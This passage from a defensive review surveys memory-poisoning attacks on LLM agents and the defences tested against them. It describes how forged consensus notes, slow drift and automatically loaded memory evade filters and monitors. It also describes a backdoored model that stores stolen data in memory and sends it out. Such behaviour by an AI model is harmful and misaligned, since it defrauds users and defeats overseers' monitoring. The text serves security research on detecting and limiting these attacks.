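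The retrieval screen examines each fetched record together with the user's request. It drops records that are irrelevant, contain instructions from an untrusted source, make unverifiable claims from outside sources, or contradict trusted information. With the screen and the strictest saving policy combined, the average end-to-end attack success rate was below 12 percent for the larger models and 20 percent for Llama. The screen must have stopped many of the records that Llama had wrongly saved to memory.

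AM-Sentry reduced performance only slightly. On A-Mem, one of the five memory designs, scores for matching the reference answers fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the weaker cases. These tests used questions about a simulated working week, so they would not detect the loss of a rejected record that no question covered. The researchers chose the weights in their formulas by intuition and tested only attackers who didn't know about AM-Sentry. An attacker who knew the checklist could rewrite a message until it passed.

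### When the same words can be true or false

Suppose two companies receive identical emails saying that Northgate has a new bank account. At one company the notice is genuine, and at the other it comes from a fraudster. A filter that reads only the text has to give the same answer to both. If genuine and false notices are worded alike, then

$$\Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{false notice}) = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{genuine notice})$$

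so the filter can catch more fraud only by rejecting more genuine notices. A more capable model doesn't solve this, because the information it needs isn't in the record.

Sensible advice in a memory record can be harmful in the wrong context. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a record telling an agent to prioritise emails that look urgent, which helps an attacker whose phishing email looks urgent. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark, Agent Security Bench, in which detectors based on language models missed 66 percent of poisoned records.

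Content filters can still help, since many attacks contain commands or other visible signs. But a filter's success against those attacks doesn't reliably predict how it will handle a plain false statement.

### Comparing the conclusions that records lead to

Wei and colleagues respond by comparing records with one another in the context of the current request. Their defence, A-MemGuard, works in four steps:

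1. For each fetched record, the agent's model explains how that record alone would lead from the request to an action.
2. The system reduces each explanation to a chain of entities and relations, called a reasoning path.
3. It measures how far each path diverges from the others and drops records whose paths diverge too much.
4. It saves the divergent paths as "lessons". If the agent's final plan resembles one of them, the agent has to reconsider.

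If $\mathcal{M}_r$ is the set of fetched records, $\rho_i$ the path from record $m_i$, $P$ the set of all paths and $\tau$ the threshold, the records that remain are

$$\mathcal{M}_{\text{val}} = \{\, m_i \in \mathcal{M}_r : S_{\text{div}}(\rho_i, P) \le \tau \,\}$$

If the office assistant fetches four records of past payments to Northgate's usual account and one record with a new account, the fifth record's path stands out. The filter doesn't have to detect suspicious wording.

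Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard reduces the ASR by over 95 percent, and by over 97 percent for EHRAgent. The reduction was smaller, at over 60 percent, for indirect attacks in which the agent stores its own mistakes and builds on them. A-MemGuard also had the highest accuracy on harmless tasks among the defences they compared.

A-MemGuard needs several records on the same matter. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning while memories form, uses an adapted version that skips the comparison when there is only one record. *When Agents Remember Too Much* argues that A-MemGuard can't work on memories made of facts, because facts contain no reasoning to compare. That seems too strong, since A-MemGuard generates the reasoning from each record at retrieval. But a supplier's bank account may well appear in only one record, leaving no other records to compare it with.

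The majority of records can also be out of date. If Northgate really has changed banks, the one correct record is the outlier. A-MemGuard would drop it and might save the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid.

An attacker can exploit the same rule by planting records that support one another. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* describes FARMA, an attack that forges an agent's notes about its past decisions. By default, the attacker plants three notes, each claiming that the agent has completed a safety check. Further notes then cite the earlier ones as precedent. When the agent fetches these notes together, the false claim becomes the consensus. In the paper's tests, FARMA defeated A-MemGuard and had an ASR of up to 100 percent against undefended agents.

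Wei and colleagues assume that nearly all of an agent's memory is genuine, but their defence compares only the records the agent fetches. If it fetches five, three false records form a majority, even in a store with 10,000 genuine ones. FARMA's attacker can write to the memory directly and label the notes as the agent's own, so the reported success rate doesn't apply to an attacker who can only send an email. MemIncept suggests that ordinary requests can also plant records that work together, although it was not designed with this defence in mind.

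The FARMA paper proposes a filter, SENTINEL, which checks the structure of a note for five signs of forged reasoning. It reduced FARMA's ASR to as low as zero and raised no false alarms on 326 genuine notes. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, argues that coordinated attacks also leave signs in the metadata about how records arrived, which filters that read only content ignore.

### Rare poison and frequent false alarms

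Record filters have the same problem with rare events as probes for backdoors. Suppose that 1 record in 10,000 is poisoned, and that a filter catches 95 percent of poisoned records and wrongly flags 3 percent of genuine ones. Among a million records:

| | Poisoned | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 95 | 29,997 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 969,903 |

The filter raises about 316 false alarms for each true one. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of poisoned records, $s$ the share of them that the filter catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged record is really poisoned is

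$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95}{0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.9999 \times 0.03} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 percent. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

None of the defences above has evidence of such a low false-alarm rate. The *MemPoison* calibration allows a rate of 15 percent, which would produce about 1,600 false alarms for each true one, even if the filter caught 95 percent of the poison. SENTINEL raised no false alarms on 326 genuine notes, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.9 percent, which could still mean more than 90 false alarms for each poisoned record. Deshmukh and Das say that no earlier defence guarantees a limit on false alarms that still holds after the operator switches to another language model.

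The effect of a false alarm depends on how the system handles flagged records. If it rejects them automatically, the agent silently loses 3 percent of its legitimate records. If it asks the user to review them, an assistant that stores 20 records a day will raise about 18 false alarms a month and detect a real attack roughly once every 17 months, and most users would start approving everything long before they saw a real attack.

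The real share of poisoned records is unknown. It would be much higher for a company that someone is targeting, and it differs between kinds of records. If 1 in 100 notices of changed bank details were false, the same filter would raise only about three false alarms for each true one. Genuine and false notices look so similar that a 3 percent false-alarm rate may be optimistic. But suppliers rarely change banks, so the assistant could ask the manager to confirm every such notice without relying on the filter.

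## Monitoring behaviour and limiting what memory can authorise

A filter can't distinguish a false notice about Northgate's bank account from a genuine one with the same wording. A defender can instead watch what the agent does after it reads its memory, or limit the actions a record can lead to, whatever its content.

### A memory lookup before an email

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tests a detector that reads only the agent's log of tool calls. The paper first appeared as *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*. Its earlier versions recommended the detector as a first filter, but Leong has since withdrawn that advice.

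In the tested attack, a poisoned document causes the agent to store a rule that directs outgoing email to an outside address. In a later session, the user asks for an ordinary email. One memory tool lists the names of the stored records but not their contents, so the agent has to call a second tool to read the address before sending the email. As long as the address is available only through that tool, every successful attack leaves a lookup followed by an email in the log, however the attacker words the rule.

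In controlled tests that met this condition, the lookup came first in all 289 successful attacks across 87 scenarios. No single planned test was large enough to show that exceptions occur in fewer than 10 percent of cases.

The simplest detector flags any session with a lookup before an email. The table gives its results, starting with 2,520 poisoned sessions on nine open models.

| Sessions | Flagged | Percent |
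|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,879 of 1,919 | 97.9 |
| Attacks that a defence or the model stopped | 40 of 601 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary work, memory lookup optional | 514 of 2,080 | 24.7 |
| Ordinary work, memory lookup required | 1,199 of 2,080 | 57.6 |
| Successful attacks, memory loaded automatically | 0 of 57 | 0 |

The 6.7 percent comes from sessions in which an attack failed, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary work would trigger a false alarm. In ordinary work, an agent often looks up a deadline or contact and then writes an email, which produces the same log. If 1 session in 100 were an attack, even the lower rate for ordinary work would produce about 25 false alarms for each real attack detected.

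The false-alarm rate also depends on the model and its tools. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models triggered the alarm in 76 to 100 percent of ordinary sessions. GPT-4.1 never triggered it with the original lookup tool, but with a search tool instead, it searched its memory before emailing in 33 of 40 ordinary sessions.

Checking the recipient still leaves many false positives. Leong gave two models legitimate reasons to email clients, vendors and auditors. A rule that flagged an email only if there was both a memory lookup and an outside recipient still flagged 58 of 129 legitimate emails (45 percent).

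Some alarms are wrong about theft but still indicate a poisoned memory. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each showed the pattern in all 20 attack trials, but emailed only the legitimate recipient. An incident investigator would want to know about those sessions, even though blocking the emails would have been a mistake.

### When the lookup leaves no trace

The pattern disappears when the software puts records into the context without a tool call. In Leong's tests on GPT-4.1, the attack succeeded in 39 of 60 trials when the agent had to call a memory tool, and a trained version of the detector flagged all 39. When the software fetched the records itself, the attack succeeded in 57 of 60 trials and the detector flagged none. The detector would therefore miss attacks on agents such as Hermes, which load their memory automatically.

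A model can also get the information another way. When one defence removed the lookup tool, QwQ-32B still carried out the attack by using a document-search tool. The trained detector missed 31 of those 40 attacks.

In a test modelled on MINJA, the software gave GPT-4.1 the poisoned record in every trial, and none of the 141 successful attacks included a visible read of the record. Success depended heavily on the user's task. The agent addressed an email to the attacker in all 60 trials with a meeting follow-up and in none of the 60 with a compliance report. A company that tests its agent on only one kind of task could badly misjudge the risk.

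An operator can make retrieval visible again by routing it all through logged tool calls. The log would then show that the agent consulted its memory, but not which record determined the action.

For the office assistant, the equivalent pattern is a memory lookup followed by a payment. If the assistant looks up Northgate's account every month, the detector flags every payment, whether the account number is genuine or false. If the software loads the memory automatically, the detector flags none of them.

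### Following behaviour over time

Monitoring an agent over many steps can reveal changes that are not visible in any single step. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes working with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary on a study of delayed effects in 2,614 simulated trajectories of agents with memory. The attacks were chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The last two could evade checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions.

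A backdoor record has no effect until its trigger arrives, so there may be nothing abnormal in the earlier steps. In slow drift, each step can be close enough to the previous one to pass. Suppose the office assistant may pay invoices of up to £1,000 without asking, and a series of planted notes raises this limit by 8 percent a month. A check that flags any change above 10 percent passes every step, although after ten months the limit is

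$$1000 \times 1.08^{10} \approx 2159$$

pounds. A monitor that compares each new limit with the original one would raise an alarm in the second month, when the total increase reaches 16.6 percent.

History is less useful as a warning against a backdoor record, because the behaviour before the trigger gives the monitor little to detect. History can still help an investigator connect a wrong payment to a note from weeks earlier. The trajectories were also simulated. An agent's normal work changes with its users' needs, and Leong's results show how misleading a detector's performance can be without tests on ordinary sessions.

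*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) calls a related attack the hardest to detect. In that attack, an agent earns trust by behaving normally for a long time, then starts writing poisoned entries to a shared memory. Detecting it requires statistically comparing the agent's current behaviour with its earlier behaviour.

*DriftGuard* (2026) aims to measure how much each retrieved record contributes to a change in behaviour. The direct method reruns the task once without each record, so $K$ records require $K$ extra runs. If the office assistant pays the usual account when one note is missing and a new account when it is present, that note caused the change. The manager still has to find out which account is correct. The method could also miss two false notes if either is enough to cause the change, since removing one would leave the other in place.

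### Records that keep the authority of their source

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a defence that limits what a record can authorise based on where its text came from, without deciding whether the record is true. A monitor outside the model labels each record when the agent stores it, based on the channel the text came through. Content from the user or a trusted tool can support an action such as a payment. The agent's own notes can inform its work. Text from a web page or an unknown sender can't authorise any action, but it can still appear in an answer with its source shown.

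The monitor also tracks what each record was made from. If $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the sources of a new record $y$, and $c(y)$ is the authority of the channel that produced it, the rule amounts to

$$a(y) = \min\big(c(y),\, a(x_1),\, \dots,\, a(x_n)\big)$$

with the order untrusted < agent < trusted. Rewriting a text therefore can't raise its authority.

Before a consequential action, the monitor takes the value that matters for security, such as the payee's account number, and applies these rules in order:

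1. If no untrusted record led to the value, it allows the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted sources support the value, it allows the action.
3. If the user has just approved this exact action, it allows the action once.
4. Otherwise, it blocks the action.

When the false email about Northgate arrives, the assistant may save the new account number, but the record is untrusted. At the next payment, the monitor traces the account number to that record and looks for independent support, such as an entry in the company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank. If it finds none, the manager has to decide. A genuine change of account gets the same treatment until the register and the bank confirm it. Unlike a content filter, the monitor can keep the notice in the meantime.

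### How a record can lose its source

Louck describes three ways in which untrusted text can come to look trusted:

- **The agent's own summary.** The assistant reads the email and writes "Northgate's account has changed" in its notes. A system that loses the link to the email may treat the note as the assistant's own knowledge. Under Louck's rule, the note stays untrusted.
- **An echo from a trusted tool.** The assistant passes the email to a trusted document tool, which returns the false number in a neat table. Louck's monitor marks the output as untrusted because one of the inputs was. It doesn't need to know how the tool works.
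- **Manufactured agreement.** The attacker sends several emails that confirm one another. They don't count as support, because only independent trusted sources do.

The second rule depends on the sources being independent. Two services that copy from the same database would repeat the same mistake, so the monitor counts them as one source. Louck tested this rule by having compromised trusted sources confirm the attacker's value. The attack never succeeded with one compromised source, but it succeeded in 67 percent of trials with two independent ones. Requiring three sources reduced this to zero but also led to more requests for confirmation.

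### What the proof covers

Louck used a model checker, a program that examines every state a simplified system can reach. The system had three memory slots, allowed at most two sessions and required two trusted sources. The checker found successful attacks when the rules relied on a record's content or on a link that rewriting can erase, and when records were not labelled as they were written. With the full set of rules, none of the 3,270 reachable states allowed an untrusted record to cause an unauthorised action.

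A further check and a handwritten argument together extend the result towards memories of any size and any number of sessions, but the general case does not yet have a complete machine-checked proof.

All of this assumes that the monitor labels every source correctly, that an attacker can't compromise enough independent sources, and that nobody else can approve actions in the user's name. The monitor must also know which record a value came from. This is hard when the model combines fragments from several records in its own reasoning, as it might if an attacker planted an account number in two halves. Louck acknowledges that the current design doesn't fully solve this problem.

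A reliable label doesn't guarantee that a record is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) tested a defence that kept only records with a valid signature from an authorised writer. The attack success rate (ASR) was still 99 to 100 percent on three models when the attack used forged notes about the agent's past reasoning. The ASR fell to zero when the agent ignored memory and repeated the safety step every time, but the agent could then never skip a step it had already completed.

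### Measured protection and its cost

Louck compared the defence with simple versions of its competitors on eight models. The ASR is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. "Disguised source" averages the three methods described above, and the last two columns cover legitimate actions that rely on outside information. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | ASR, direct | ASR, disguised source | Allowed with trusted support | Allowed automatically without it |
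|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content score | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Links to earlier records | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Source checks within one session | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Origin-bound authority | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The new defence's result of zero follows almost directly from its rules, because the benchmark's monitor always knows the true source. The competing defences' failures are also partly built in. For example, the version that checks sources within one session treats all stored memory as clean.

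A test with Mem0, which rewrites records before storing them, is more informative. The defence reduced the attack's success rate from 50 percent of 96 trials to zero, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions with or without it. The labels survived because the monitor keeps them in its own log, where Mem0 can't change them.

Louck reports no loss of usefulness, but the 100 percent in the table covers only legitimate actions with enough trusted support. Every legitimate action without that support needed the user's confirmation. In a separate test, usefulness fell from 96 to 77 percent when Louck removed the rule that lets trusted sources support outside information. It is unknown how often a real company would have two independent sources for a routine action.

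The defence also leaves ordinary answers largely unprotected. A false preference could still influence a product recommendation, which is what the companies in Microsoft's report wanted.

It may sometimes be simpler to keep important facts out of memory. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford course report, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant records that the agent would retrieve. The agent could also consult an authoritative tool, and it often saw the false record but still gave the correct value. For example, an office assistant that takes account numbers only from the supplier register does not need to remember them.

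### Asking the user

A confirmation protects the user only if it covers the exact action. In Louck's design, each approval applies to one tool, one value, one amount and one use, so an attacker can't obtain approval for a payment to Northgate and then change the account number. A general "yes" protects much less, since an attacker can make it the trigger for a hidden command, as in the conditional commands that Dash and colleagues tested.

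The manager also needs to see the new account number and be told that it came from an email, which gives them a reason to phone the supplier. A request that reads only "Pay Northgate £4,200?" looks routine. The benchmark counts how often an action needs confirmation, but not how often a person would approve a fraudulent one.

### Expiry and separate stores

Waiting does little to weaken a stored attack. When Louck put up to eight other sessions between planting a record and using it, the attack success rate against the undefended agent stayed between 51 and 61 percent. An expiry date could help if it causes the record to be deleted before anyone makes the relevant request.

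Suppose the assistant pays Northgate every 30 days and deletes untrusted records after 10 days. A false notice that arrives at a random time would have a one-in-three chance of still being in memory at the next payment. But an attacker who knows when the invoice is due can send the notice the day before. The assistant would also delete genuine notices, so a user would need a way to confirm and keep them.

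Separate stores for each user would stop query-only attacks such as MINJA, because the attacker's records could no longer reach the victim. Separate stores for each project might have limited MemoryTrap, which affected all of a developer's projects.

Separate memory stores don't stop a content attacker, because the attacker's email reaches the victim's own store. *SuperLocalMemory* keeps its records on the user's computer and claims that no remote agent can write to them unless the user starts the tool call. But the user could start such a call while working on a poisoned document.

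### Removing poisoned records

Deleting the original false record after an attack may not remove all the poison from memory. *MemoryDojo* distinguishes persistence, in which the original record stays in memory, from propagation, in which the agent creates new poisoned records or rewrites clean ones to include the poison. Once the office assistant has paid the false account, it might store a note that the latest Northgate payment went there. That note can mislead it next month even if someone has deleted the original record.

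The simplest remedy is to restore a copy of the memory from before the attack. If the company discovers the fraud after 30 days and the assistant stores 20 records a day, restoring the copy loses about 600 records, most of them probably genuine. If the company had a log of what each record came from, it could delete only the false record and everything derived from it. It would then have to check that the assistant no longer uses the false account number, since the log might be incomplete.

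### A backdoored model that keeps its progress in memory

Most of these defences assume an honest model and a false memory record. In the attack by Dai and colleagues, the model is malicious and uses memory to carry stolen data from one session to another. The likely effects below are inferred from the design of that attack, not from experiments.

| Defence | Likely effect on the backdoored model |
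|---|---|
| Flagging a lookup before an email | None if the software loads the notes automatically, as it did in the tests |
| Monitoring over time | May connect the file access to the later email, perhaps only after the data has left |
| Confirmation of each outside recipient | Stops the theft if the user refuses, though the data stays in memory |
| Expiry | Breaks the attack if the notes expire between steps, unless the model renews them |
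| Separate stores for each user | None, because the attack needs only one user's memory |
| Deleting the notes | Stops the current attempt, but another trigger can start a new one |

Whether origin-bound authority blocks an email to the attacker depends on which rule the monitor applies. If the model learned the attacker's address in training, the address doesn't come from an untrusted record, so Louck's first rule allows the email. The paper also describes a stricter monitor that allows an action only if its value comes from a trusted source or has enough trusted support. This monitor would block an address from the model's weights, but it would also need a trusted source for every address the agent uses.

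Even the stricter version checks only where the data is going. If the backdoored model sent the file's contents to an approved address that the attacker could read, the monitor would allow it. To prevent this, the system would also have to label the contents as confidential and keep that label on every copy in memory, so that a later session with network access couldn't send them out.
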